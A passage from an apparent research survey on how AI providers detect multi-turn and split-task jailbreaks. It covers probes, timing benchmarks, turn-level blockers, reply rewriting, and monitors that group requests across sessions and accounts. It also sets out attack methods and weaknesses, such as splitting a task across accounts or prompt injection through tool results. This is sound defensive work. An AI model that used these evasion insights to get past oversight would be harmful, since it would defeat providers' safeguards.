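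A probe's results may also depend on whether it reads the user's messages or the model's replies. Husieva and Alvarez discuss earlier work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who examined activations on the replies. As Crescendo conversations went on, those activations moved toward the region typical of harmless content, though the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues covered only five attacks on one model.

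Husieva and Alvarez used the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones as a rough indicator of refusal. They also found that harmfulness was only weakly aligned with this direction, so a multi-turn attack may succeed even though the model still represents the conversation as harmful. If so, a detector fitted to refusal could miss attacks that one fitted to harm would catch. Husieva and Alvarez did not alter the model's activations to test whether these cause its behavior.

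Fitting a detector to whole conversations instead of single prompts, as Anthropic does with its production probe, would probably help, but conversations from one attack method are not enough. Directions learned from Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar to each other, while those from X-Teaming differed more and transferred less well. A developer using GradSafe would also have to choose the window size separately for each model, because the best size differed between Llama and Qwen.

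## Choosing the turn at which to intervene

Most evaluations of monitors check whether a running score or classifier flags an attack at any point, but the timing also matters. A monitor that flags early may stop someone whose preparation is innocent, and one that flags late may miss the chance to keep the attacker from getting what they need. In the phishing case, blocking the password-reset email may turn away a legitimate employee, while blocking the conversation after the last answer would be too late to protect anyone.

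Li and colleagues recommend that monitors report the earliest point at which the harmful objective becomes identifiable. A provider still has to decide whether to act at that point or wait until the model is about to do something harmful.

### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark that scores timing directly. It contains about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email and web search, works through a user's requests. The transcripts number every message separately, including tool calls and their results, so the positions below are messages rather than turns:

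- E, the evidence onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to a concretely harmful action.
- O, the goal onset, is the first message in which it commits to the overall harmful goal.
- X, the execution onset, is the first tool call at or after O, or O itself if no call follows.

The harm window is W = [E, X]. If σₜ is the monitor's suspicion score at message t and θ is its threshold, the first flag is at

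F = min { t : σₜ ≥ θ },

or at infinity if the monitor never flags. Interval credit is 1 if E ≤ F ≤ X and 0 otherwise. Its average over harmful conversations is the share that the monitor flags in time, whereas recall also counts early and late flags. The best monitor is the one that maximizes

P(E ≤ F ≤ X | harmful), subject to P(F < ∞ | harmless) ≤ 0.1.

One of the benchmark's examples is a phishing attack with 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71:

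| Message | What the agent does | Credit for a first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | saves a draft of the phishing email | none, too early |
| 25 | commits to sending it to a company's employees (E) | full |
| 67 | commits to sending the company's financial data to the attacker (O) | full |
| 68 | makes the tool call that sends the data (X) | full |
| 71 | reports that it has finished | none, too late |

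A flag at message 67 gets the same credit as one at message 25, although by message 67 the agent has collected employees' passwords and used them to log in. The window in this conversation is 44 messages wide, compared with a median of 10 for the benchmark's decomposition attacks.

The start of the window also depends on the provider's policy. Pramod and colleagues don't count the draft at message 14 as harmful because nobody has received it. A chat provider that prohibits writing phishing emails would want a flag at that message.

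### Good detection but poor timing

For the decomposition attacks, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm. The harmful sequences split a goal into 3 to 13 requests. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and made up the tool results. The researchers also made a second version of each harmful conversation with harmless requests mixed in. The results below combine both versions, but the timing figures leave out 105 conversations with no concretely harmful action.

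The monitors differ in what they read and what they judge. These results use Gemma 4 as the monitor, with recall and interval credit each at the best threshold that flags no more than 10% of harmless conversations:

| Monitor | What it reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | Interval credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | the agent's current message | the agent's action | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 |
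| Sequential | the whole conversation so far | the intent behind the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 |
| Action-based sequential | the whole conversation so far | the agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 |
| Extract-and-evaluate | quotes that a separate call selects from the conversation | how suspicious the agent is | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 |

The sequential monitor's AUC of 0.960 means it scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one 96% of the time. It flags 95.6% of the harmful conversations, but its first flag falls within the harm window in at most 16.6% of them. Nearly all the mistimed flags are early. DecomposedHarm's own evaluation would not have revealed this, because it credits any flag at or before the request that makes the goal achievable.

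The sequential monitor's interval credit of 0.166 understates how well it works, because the monitor scores every message, including the user's, and often flags the request just before the agent commits to harm. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its interval credit rose to 0.410. A provider could use a flag on the request just as well, since the agent has not yet acted.

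However, the thresholds in the table were chosen using the test conversations. With thresholds fixed on a separate sample of harmless conversations, the best monitor's interval credit fell from 0.495 to 0.378, and the sequential monitor's fell to 0.038. The action-based sequential monitor fell to 0.214, below the single-message monitor's 0.334. With Qwen3.6 as the monitor, the action-based sequential version stayed slightly ahead of the single-message version, at 0.395 against 0.364. Reading the whole conversation clearly improves detection, but the evidence that it improves timing is mixed.

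Of 21 early flags that the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label had been placed too late, and one was on a conversation that had no harmful content up to that point. Accepting flags up to four messages before E raised the interval credit of five monitors by 0.14 to 0.27.

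The benchmark also includes prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from a tool result, such as an email, rather than from the user. On these attacks, the sequential monitor's AUC was only 0.521, while the action-based version reached 0.985. The harmless conversations contain the same instruction, but the agent ignores it, so a monitor has to judge the agent's actions.

All these conversations are synthetic, and Claude Opus 5, rather than a person, labeled the message where the harm begins (the evidence onset). GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 40 of the same conversations and marked the same message in 27 (67.5%). The two models' labels differed mainly on whether an action was harmful at all, so some apparent timing errors may be errors in the labels.

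### When the model refuses by itself

A monitor may also flag a conversation in which the agent was about to refuse. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful conversations up to the evidence onset and replaced the agent's next step with a refusal. The agent in these copies never does anything concretely harmful, so the benchmark counts every flag as a false positive.

Monitors that judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most of the models tested, even with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations. They flagged the preparation that came before the refusal, and almost never the refusal itself.

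The sequential monitor flagged 82% to 99% on nine models. It usually scored the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion, apparently because a refusal that mentions fraud seems to confirm that the user was attempting it.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on their use. If a flag blocks the conversation, the monitor interrupts an agent that would have stopped by itself. If it only selects conversations for review, it may be useful, since the user was pursuing a harmful goal. The exact rates are uncertain because the refusal tests used an earlier set of labels, and the onset moved in 294 of the 548 conversations when Claude relabeled them.

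### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

In a chat without tools, the harm usually lies in the information the user receives. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation and the model's candidate reply, then passes or blocks the reply. It aims to block the earliest reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm.

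Let xₜ be the conversation up to turn t, including the candidate reply, and g the harmful goal. Suff(xₜ, g) is 1 if the information in xₜ would let a capable person achieve g, and 0 otherwise. The turn to block is

t* = min { t : Suff(xₜ, g) = 1 },

or infinity if the conversation never provides enough. This turn depends on the replies as well as the requests. The same questions may lead to harm if the model answers in detail but not if it gives only general guidance, so a monitor that reads only the user's messages cannot reliably find t*.

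In the phishing case, TurnGate should let the first two pieces through and block the third. The attacker keeps the first two, so the block helps only if the missing piece is hard to get elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on a dataset of 8,000 attack dialogues and 8,000 harmless ones about chemistry and cybersecurity, holding some back for validation and testing. In each attack dialogue, an attacker agent pursued a harmful goal until an evaluator judged that it had enough information, and t* labels that turn. The harmless dialogues use similar technical vocabulary, so TurnGate cannot rely on alarming words to detect attacks.

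TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It first learned the correct decision at each turn through supervised fine-tuning, then went through reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on timing. It earns a reward for passing replies before t* and for blocking at t*, and a penalty for missing t* or blocking a harmless dialogue. The penalty for blocking an attack early, at turn F, is

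c(1 − φ), where one version uses φ = F/t*.

If t* is 5, a block at turn 4 incurs a fifth of the full penalty c, while a block at turn 1 incurs four-fifths.

These are the results on held-out dialogues, in percent:

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Attacks blocked at t* | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
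| Qwen3-4B, trained on one label per dialogue | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| TurnGate after supervised fine-tuning | 84.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate after both stages | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

A model trained with one label per dialogue catches the most attacks, but it blocks most of them too early and also blocks 39% of harmless dialogues. Training with a label for each turn reduces this problem. Adding reinforcement learning then cut missed attacks by 20.2 percentage points, but 13.1 of those points were attacks blocked too early and only 7.1 were attacks blocked at the right turn.

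TurnGate still blocks about one in six harmless dialogues. These dialogues cover the same technical subjects as the attacks, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary conversations, but it might not be for those of chemists and security researchers.

It also depends on training data that covers the subject. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. The version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the one trained on chemistry. Missed attacks more than doubled in both cases, though Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate.

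In a live test where the attacker could change tactics after a block, attack success rose from 26% after one round of attempts to just under 68% after five.

### Checking before or after the model writes

TurnGate has to wait for the candidate reply. Guida and colleagues tested how much a monitor can catch before the model writes anything. Three of the Cognitive Firewall's checks read the conversation before the model replies, and the fourth reads the finished reply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each arrangement blocked before the user received anything harmful:

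| Attack | Checks before the reply only | Reply check only | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 96 | 34 | 100 |
| ActorAttack | 54 | 60 | 78 |
| Human-written attacks | 68 | 66 | 86 |

The early checks work best against Crescendo because its escalation is visible in the conversation. The parts of an ActorAttack conversation often become harmful only when the reply combines them, so the reply check contributes more against that attack.

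A high rate of early blocking can overstate a defense's benefit. Only 10% of the Crescendo attacks succeeded without a defense, so most of the early blocks stopped attacks that would have failed anyway. Blocking those attacks does no harm, but legitimate conversations can also escalate, and Guida and colleagues did not measure how many such conversations the checks would block.

### Refusing or giving a limited answer

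The best time to intervene depends on how much the intervention hinders a legitimate user. In TurnGate's experiments, a block replaces the reply with a refusal and ends the conversation. A limited answer, like the general information that TRACE gives at its "caution" level, hinders a legitimate user less but also prevents less harm.

Suppose p is the probability that the user has a harmful goal, m is the harm that an intervention would prevent in that case, and c is its cost to a legitimate user. Intervening is better than doing nothing if pm > (1 − p)c, or

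p > c / (c + m).

A refusal with c = 1 and m = 9 is worthwhile above a probability of 10%, and a limited answer with c = 0.2 and m = 4.5 is worthwhile above about 4%. The limited answer is better than the refusal up to about 15%, and the refusal is better above that. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a provider might limit its answers several turns before it would refuse.

A limited answer can also postpone the turn that TurnGate is designed to detect. If the reply leaves out the detail that would complete the harmful task, the conversation can continue safely, but the monitor must then check every later reply because the user may ask for that detail again.

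### Rewriting replies to mislead an automated attacker

D-Judge changes replies from the first turn without trying to detect an attack, so it doesn't have to choose when to intervene. Gong and colleagues designed it against attacker agents that use a judge model to rate, after each reply, how close they are to their goal. If the new score is no higher than the best so far, the attacker usually revises its message and tries again.

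D-Judge uses a language model to rewrite each reply so that it keeps its meaning but receives a misleading score. Its semantic gate rejects the rewrite unless the original and the rewrite imply each other.

For example, D-Judge might make a harmless first reply score 3 on a five-point scale instead of the usual 1. If a later reply brings real progress but scores only 2, the attacker treats it as a failure and revises a message that was working. If a harmless reply receives the maximum score, the attacker may stop because it believes it has succeeded.

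To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues had a language model write more and less harmful-sounding versions of moderately harmful replies. Llama Guard estimated how unsafe each version looked. The rewriter learned from pairs with the same meaning but different estimates, first through supervised fine-tuning and then through DPO, which favored rewrites that looked more harmful. Training uses comparisons instead of absolute scores because the defender doesn't know which judge an attacker will use or how that judge's scale works.

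When protecting GPT-4o, D-Judge reduced the success rates of all five multi-turn attacks and both single-turn attacks tested. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success. Gong and colleagues report a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. They also found that D-Judge and circuit breakers worked better together than either alone.

However, D-Judge does not remove harmful information, because its rewrites are supposed to preserve the meaning of the protected model's answers. If the model gives a prohibited answer, the attacker still receives the content. A person who reads the replies can also judge them without a score. The method is therefore most useful against automated attacks that depend on feedback, and much less useful against a decomposition attacker who has planned the requests in advance.

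### Refusing a manipulator but supporting a victim

The right response sometimes depends on who is asking, because someone who wants to pressure a partner into secrecy may describe the same situation as someone under that pressure. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies this problem with 1,000 five-turn dialogues, half from users who want to manipulate another person and half from potential victims.

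HRGuard checks the user's messages before the model replies, the reply afterward, or both. It keeps a risk score that decays, and acts when the score or the risk of a single turn is high enough, or when it finds a severe sign such as financial grooming. It then gives a fixed refusal and ends the conversation. Potential victims should instead get help recognizing the danger, setting boundaries and finding support.

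These are averages over eight models, as scored by GPT-4o mini:

| Safeguard | Manipulators' dialogues with harmful help | Victims' dialogues with protective guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.9% | 86.3% |
| General safety prompt | 52.9% | 92.9% |
| Check before the reply | 13.0% | 85.8% |
| Check after the reply | 10.1% | 85.9% |
| Both checks | 0.0% | 86.1% |
| Safety prompt and check after the reply | 4.1% | 92.1% |

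Results for the single checks varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the check after the reply, the rate of harmful help was below 1% on seven models but 79.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, almost the same as with no safeguard. The check before the reply had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate was 72.6%.

The support for victims comes from the underlying model, and the safety prompt improves it. HRGuard does not contribute, because in these tests it is given each user's role in advance and skips the victims' dialogues. A deployed system would have to infer the role from the conversation, and a manipulator could pose as a victim to avoid the checks.

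## Detecting one task split across many sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads only one session at a time cannot connect it with others. To test defenses that do connect sessions, researchers need tasks where splitting the request helps the attacker. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), published in 2025 and revised in April 2026, is a method for generating such tasks. It has produced two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

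### Questions that are refused and difficult

A BSD question must have a correct answer, be consistently refused by strong models, and be too hard for a weak open model. The test needs the last two conditions to measure what an attacker gains by splitting a request. If the strong model answered the question directly, nobody would need to split it, and the BSD paper reports that splitting such questions lowers accuracy. If the attacker's own model could already answer the question, a correct result would not show that the strong model had helped.

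Few questions meet all three conditions. GPT-4.1 wrote 7,500 candidate biology questions based on WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge whose questions strong models almost never refuse. Only 57 passed the filters, and the developers removed the seven most similar, leaving 50. The cybersecurity set has just 15 questions, so its results are rough.

The simulated attacker has a weak model without safety training and access to a strong model with it. The weak model divides the question, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model uses those answers to choose an option. The measure of help, called misuse uplift, is

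uplift = accuracy with the strong model's answers − accuracy of the weak model alone.

When Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model in the main tests, both divided the questions and answered the parts itself, its accuracy stayed near 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The uplift therefore comes from the strong model's answers, not from dividing the questions.

The developers also tried much larger open models in the attacker's role. These are their scores on the biology questions:

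| Attacker's model | Alone | With answers from GPT-5 | With answers from Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

The questions are evidently too hard only for small models. Qwen3 235B gained nothing from GPT-5, so this kind of benchmark will need harder questions as open models improve. Llama's large uplift is partly misleading, because its low score on its own was partly due to refusals, and an attacker who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

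### Remembering a user's most suspicious queries

BSD also tests whether a defender can recognize the parts of a split task. For comparison, it uses parts of WMDP questions, which cover similar subjects but count as harmless because strong models answer them. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 when judging one part at a time and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

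A defender can do better by collecting each user's queries from all sessions. The simplest way to check them is to read only the latest 30 or so. This works when a large share of those are harmful, but a busy user's harmless queries soon push older evidence out of the set being read.

BSD's alternative keeps a buffer of each user's most suspicious queries instead of the most recent ones. The buffer holds up to 30 queries, selected for the highest individual harm scores. At each new query, a language model reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or benign. If the model labels a user harmful, the service refuses all further requests from that user.

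Suppose a user has sent 400 queries, and 8 of them, evenly spaced, belong to a harmful task. The latest 30 queries contain at most one of the 8. A buffer of the 30 highest-scoring queries contains all 8 as long as no more than 22 of the 392 harmless queries score higher than the lowest-scoring of the 8.

In tests with 10 to 400 queries per user, the buffer raised the fine-tuned Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the larger Llama 3 70B's from 0.71 to 0.86. Small guard models seem to lack the general reasoning ability needed to find a pattern in 30 queries.

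The developers also report precision at 90% recall:

| Share of the attacker's queries that are harmful | Judging each query | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |

The buffer's precision hardly depends on how rare the harmful queries are, but more than four in five of its flags are still wrong. Even the steadiness may be an artifact. If these users also sent at most 400 queries each, then at a rate of 1 in 1,000 most of the "harmful" users sent no harmful query at all, and a detector could reach 90% recall only by flagging nearly everyone. Its precision would then mainly reflect how many harmful users the test contained. The AUC figures are better evidence that the buffer helps. (The developers list false-positive rates too, but each simply equals one minus the precision, so these are not false-positive rates in the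 usual sense.)

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) proposes a similar memory-limited reader that ranks fragments from different sessions and keeps the strongest. Its benchmark covers 26 types of attack and includes 12 scenarios in which no single session reveals the harm.

Some models need such readers more than others. In Isak and Dressman's tests with nine models, tasks split over separate sessions succeeded in 37.4% of runs on average, but some models resisted them as well as they resisted direct requests. Among the failed attacks, outright refusals were less common when the same requests were split over several turns instead of sent in one message, and less common still when they were split over several sessions.

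A per-user buffer also fails if the attacker rotates accounts, because the evidence is split across separate buffers. With twelve accounts, each buffer might hold a twelfth of it.

### Grouping requests by content

In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, four of whom had also developed BSD, presented a monitor that groups requests by content and looks for signs of misuse in each group, so it does not require information about who owns an account. It decides on each request before the service carries it out, so it can stop a campaign in progress. In the 2025 espionage case, by contrast, Anthropic connected the sessions afterward.

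Let xₜ be a new request and the conversation before it. A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only xₜ, first gives xₜ a suspicion score sₜ between 0 and 1.

Next, an embedding model converts xₜ into a list of d numbers, eₜ. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each existing cluster j has a centroid cⱼ, which is roughly the average of the lists assigned to it. The monitor finds the closest one:

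j* = arg maxⱼ ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩, with similarity rₜ = ⟨eₜ, cⱼ*⟩.

The brackets mean that the monitor multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The routing rule is:

- if rₜ < τ(route), the request starts a new cluster with eₜ as its centroid;
- otherwise, it joins cluster j*, and the monitor updates the centroid to include it.

The monitor also merges clusters that repeatedly receive the same conversations. After a two-month red-team test, the developers changed the monitor so that a request can count toward several neighboring clusters.

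Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious contexts from any account, sorted by score and without duplicates. After adding the new request, the monitor decides whether to call a second language model, the cross-context monitor. It does so if the request itself looks suspicious, though not enough for an outright refusal. It also does so if the cluster has gathered enough evidence. With s₍₁₎, s₍₂₎ and so on as the scores in the buffer from highest to lowest, the second condition is

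s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎ > θ,

and at least k contexts must exceed a minimum score. If neither condition holds, the service allows the request.

The cross-context monitor reads the highest-scoring contexts in the cluster, each with its score and session identifier, then allows or refuses the current request. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because a conversation mentions vulnerabilities or patches. The monitor could still mistake a security engineer who works on one problem in three separate chats for three people working together.

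### Three moderate signals

Suppose k = 3, θ = 1.5, the minimum score is 0.4 and τ(route) is 0.75. A request needs a score of 0.8 to trigger review by itself. Three accounts ask for technical work on the same company's login server:

| Account | Suspicion score | Similarity to the closest centroid | Result | Sum of the cluster's three highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.31 | starts a cluster | 0.50 |
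| B | 0.45 | 0.84 | joins it | 0.95 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.81 | joins it | 1.55 |

No request reaches 0.8, so a monitor that reads one account at a time would allow all three. The third request brings the sum above 1.5, and all three scores are above the minimum, so the cross-context monitor reviews the requests together. It can refuse C's request, but A and B already have their answers.

Because the sum includes only the k highest scores, a cluster does not become suspicious just by growing. If k is 3, a hundred requests that each score 0.1 would give a sum of 0.3, while the plain running total described earlier for single conversations would reach 10.

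This monitor would probably miss the phishing case. Its three requests are about different subjects, so they might end up in three clusters. Even if they were in the same cluster, their scores would be too low to flag. The method suits attacks whose parts resemble one another and look at least slightly suspicious.

### What each request costs

A monitor could instead compare each request with every earlier conversation. With N conversations stored, this requires about dN multiplications, and rebuilding all the clusters from scratch requires about dN². The online monitor compares the request only with the M centroids. The cost per request is

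Tₜ = O(1) + O(dMₜ + Mₜ log Mₜ) + qₜC,

where

- O(1) is the standard monitor's check, whose cost does not depend on how many other users there are;
- dMₜ is the cost of comparing the request with Mₜ centroids, and Mₜ log Mₜ that of sorting the results;
- C is the cost of the cross-context monitor, and qₜ is 1 if the monitor calls it and 0 if not.

With a million stored conversations, 10,000 clusters and d = 1,000, routing takes about 10 million multiplications. Searching every conversation would take a billion, and a full rebuild 10¹⁵.

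Most requests have qₜ = 0. In the simulations, about 99% of requests had delays close to those of the standard monitor. The slowest 1% included requests that had to wait for the cross-context monitor. Stored data grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

### The simulated traffic

The harmful traffic came from an automated attack in which one model, gpt-oss-120b, receives a whole cybersecurity exercise and delegates parts of it to separate GPT-5.2 agents, each starting with an empty history. The monitor reads only the GPT-5.2 agents' conversations. The exercises come from public benchmarks, and they count as misuse under the test's policy, although real providers may allow them.

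The attack meets conditions similar to BSD's. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten hard exercises, but it solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% alone, so blocking its access to GPT-5.2 would have achieved much less.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues mixed the attacks into ordinary conversations with coding and web agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. One stream, for example, contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The researchers used 50 attack tasks and repeated the evaluation five times with new harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so they differed mainly in whether the judge could read other accounts' conversations.

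| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (recall) | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | standard, more sensitive | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor caught more campaigns at comparable false-positive rates. In the last two rows, it caught the same share with less than half the false positives.

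The standard monitor did better in the traffic simulation than in a separate test by the same researchers. In that test, it caught nearly every attack divided within one conversation but only 20% of those divided among separate agents. One reason may be that a single refusal in the simulation counts as catching the whole campaign, which helps even a weak monitor when the campaign is long.

Sharing evidence across accounts also seems to speed up detection. Time to detection is the number of harmful turns the attacker completes before the monitor flags one. At a hundred to one, TTD₉₉, apparently the 99th percentile, was 25.4 turns for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the standard one. The paper's claim that detection comes about 30% earlier is based on this difference.

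That comparison mixes speed with recall, because the researchers count a missed campaign at its full length. At this setting, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the standard monitor 68.3%. Since each missed at least 15%, the slowest 1% may consist largely of attacks that neither monitor flagged. The median delay among campaigns that both monitors caught would show more clearly which one reacts sooner.

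### Why harmless traffic weakens the signal

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but the published recall figures do not show this clearly. The advantage is 6 to 12 percentage points when harmless traffic outnumbers attack traffic ten to one and about 11 points at a hundred to one, measured at different false-positive rates. The figures do show that detection becomes harder. To catch about 85% of campaigns, the monitor refused around 3% of harmless conversations at ten to one and 4.3% at a hundred to one.

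The growth of the clusters probably explains much of this. Suppose one in a hundred harmless requests on some subject receives a moderate suspicion score, and three such scores in a cluster trigger review. A cluster of 100 harmless requests would contain one moderate score on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. With 1,000 requests, the average would be ten and the chance would exceed 99%, so innocent users would trigger review in almost every cluster of that size.

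The provider can raise θ, but then weak evidence from a real campaign may no longer be enough. It can raise τ(route) to make the clusters smaller, but smaller clusters are more likely to separate the parts of an attack. It can also accept more reviews, but then the cross-context monitor may receive mostly harmless contexts, which push those from the attack out of the highest-scoring group.

Real traffic is probably far more lopsided than a hundred to one. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) illustrates the gap between test and real traffic for a different kind of misuse, in which accounts collude to copy a model by collecting its answers. Colluders make up 14% to 50% of the accounts in its test windows, but 50 colluders among 100,000 production accounts would be only 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

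If harmful conversations were equally rare, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean that the monitor refused about 29 harmless conversations for every harmful one in the traffic, caught or missed. As Pramod and colleagues point out, a provider can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small share of harmless traffic. It would therefore need a much lower false-positive rate, and the published results do not show how many campaigns the monitor would still catch at that rate.

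### Searching for a shared goal

Ordinary embeddings group texts by subject, but the parts of one task may concern different subjects. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small embedding model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to give similar embeddings to queries that serve the same goal. They trained it on matching pairs of queries from the same divided task, with queries from other tasks as contrasts. For each new query, the system retrieves the K most similar queries from a bank of past ones, and a language model evaluates them together.

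On reworded queries, the ten most similar results included an average of 64.9% of the other parts of the same task, compared with 58.8% for an embedding model more than 25 times larger. Retrieving more queries also helped the judge. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, recall for harmful tasks rose from 49.5% with one retrieved query to 76.5% with five, while precision fell only from 92.9% to 91.2%.

These tests used a bank made up entirely of divided tasks. To add realistic traffic, Liao and colleagues built a bank of 50,000 real user queries and then introduced different kinds of interference. They measured how often the top result came from the same task as the new query:

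| Contents of the bank | Top result from the same task |
|---|---|
| 50,000 real queries and the other parts of the task | 95.7% |
| the same, plus 24 other divided tasks | 91.0% |
| the same as the first, plus five close look-alikes for each test query | 77.2% |

Look-alike queries interfered far more than a large volume of unrelated ones. With both kinds present, the five embedding models compared placed a query from the same task first for only 51% to 62% of harmful queries, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones. More traffic hurts a monitor mainly when it brings more people asking similar questions. Large providers have many such users, especially in busy fields like software security.

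Errors in retrieval can also hurt innocent users. Liao and colleagues warn that a system may retrieve unrelated queries that seem to add up to a harmful plan. The service could then refuse someone because of what strangers had written. They describe their method as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a complete defense.

### When harmless users need the same parts

Sun and colleagues test the hardest version of this problem. Their benchmark has 91 programming tasks, each split into pieces, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. A defense may block no more than 1% of these matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They adapt eight practical defenses to this test, including the clustering monitor.

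Within these limits, the adapted clustering monitor blocked no attacks, and the best practical defense on the main test set let through 97.6% of them. The clustering monitor could distinguish requests for the relevant functionality from unrelated requests, with an AUC of 0.97. But once the researchers removed a telltale phrase from the harmless requests, it distinguished the attacker's requests from other people's no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50.

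The original monitor reads the agents' conversations, while the adapted one receives only the requests and account information, so this is not a direct replication. Sun and colleagues also constructed the harmless requests themselves, so the benchmark does not measure how often real users ask for the parts of a harmful task.

However, they prove a limit that applies to any defense with the same information. Three accounts might request parts A, B and C, either for three strangers who each use their own answer or for one attacker who collects all three. If the requests, accounts and times are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat the cases alike. Reading the model's replies does not help, because those would be the same too.

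When nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests from the matched ones, blocking attacks requires blocking harmless users as well. For a single attempt at each part, the lowest success rate that even an ideal defender can guarantee across all tasks is

ASR = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the expected number of matched harmless requests that the defender blocks. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task, if it blocked only the least commonly requested part of each. In this benchmark, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the 11,393 matched requests. If the defender can block only 1% of those requests, or about 114, the attacker's success rate is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%. Better language understanding cannot lower this rate, because the formula already assumes that the defender knows exactly what each request provides.

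Account history can help the defender. If the harmless requests for each part come from a stable group of users the service recognizes, while the attacker uses new accounts, the defender can make unfamiliar accounts wait for access to that part. In this favorable case, with an attacker who tries only once, an ideal defender could stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of the matched requests. The legitimate users it blocked would be those who had just opened an account.

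## What providers do with flagged accounts

A monitor can block a suspicious request, but the person who sent it can try again. To stop that person, the provider has to act on the account, which requires stored evidence and a decision about how far to trust the user. Most public information about this process comes from the providers.

### From a flag to a ban

The first response is automatic. OpenAI (2025) says its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and that it combines automated systems with human review to identify and block harmful material. By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse monitoring logs for developers using its programming interface (API). These may contain prompts, replies and classifier results.

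Reviewers can use stored logs to compare conversations. OpenAI focuses on patterns in an attacker's behavior rather than isolated exchanges with the model, according to a company report that Gizmodo quoted in 2025. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates serious cases.

Anthropic may then warn the user, suspend the account or close it. It banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second. In the second half it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. Most banned users did not appeal, so the share of bans that were mistaken could be different.

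The totals are of little use for understanding split attacks because they include breaches of Anthropic's terms and of its rules on supported countries, with no separate count for coordinated misuse. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only cases with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques.

Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities and other companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, names malware and a web domain that attackers used. Other companies can search their own records for such details.

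Outsiders have corroborated parts of these reports. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation with more than 20 targets and notes that Microsoft had already published a report on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. Microsoft's report supports the description of the attack, but it does not show how quickly Anthropic noticed the operation or whether Anthropic found every account involved.

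### The espionage campaign of 2025

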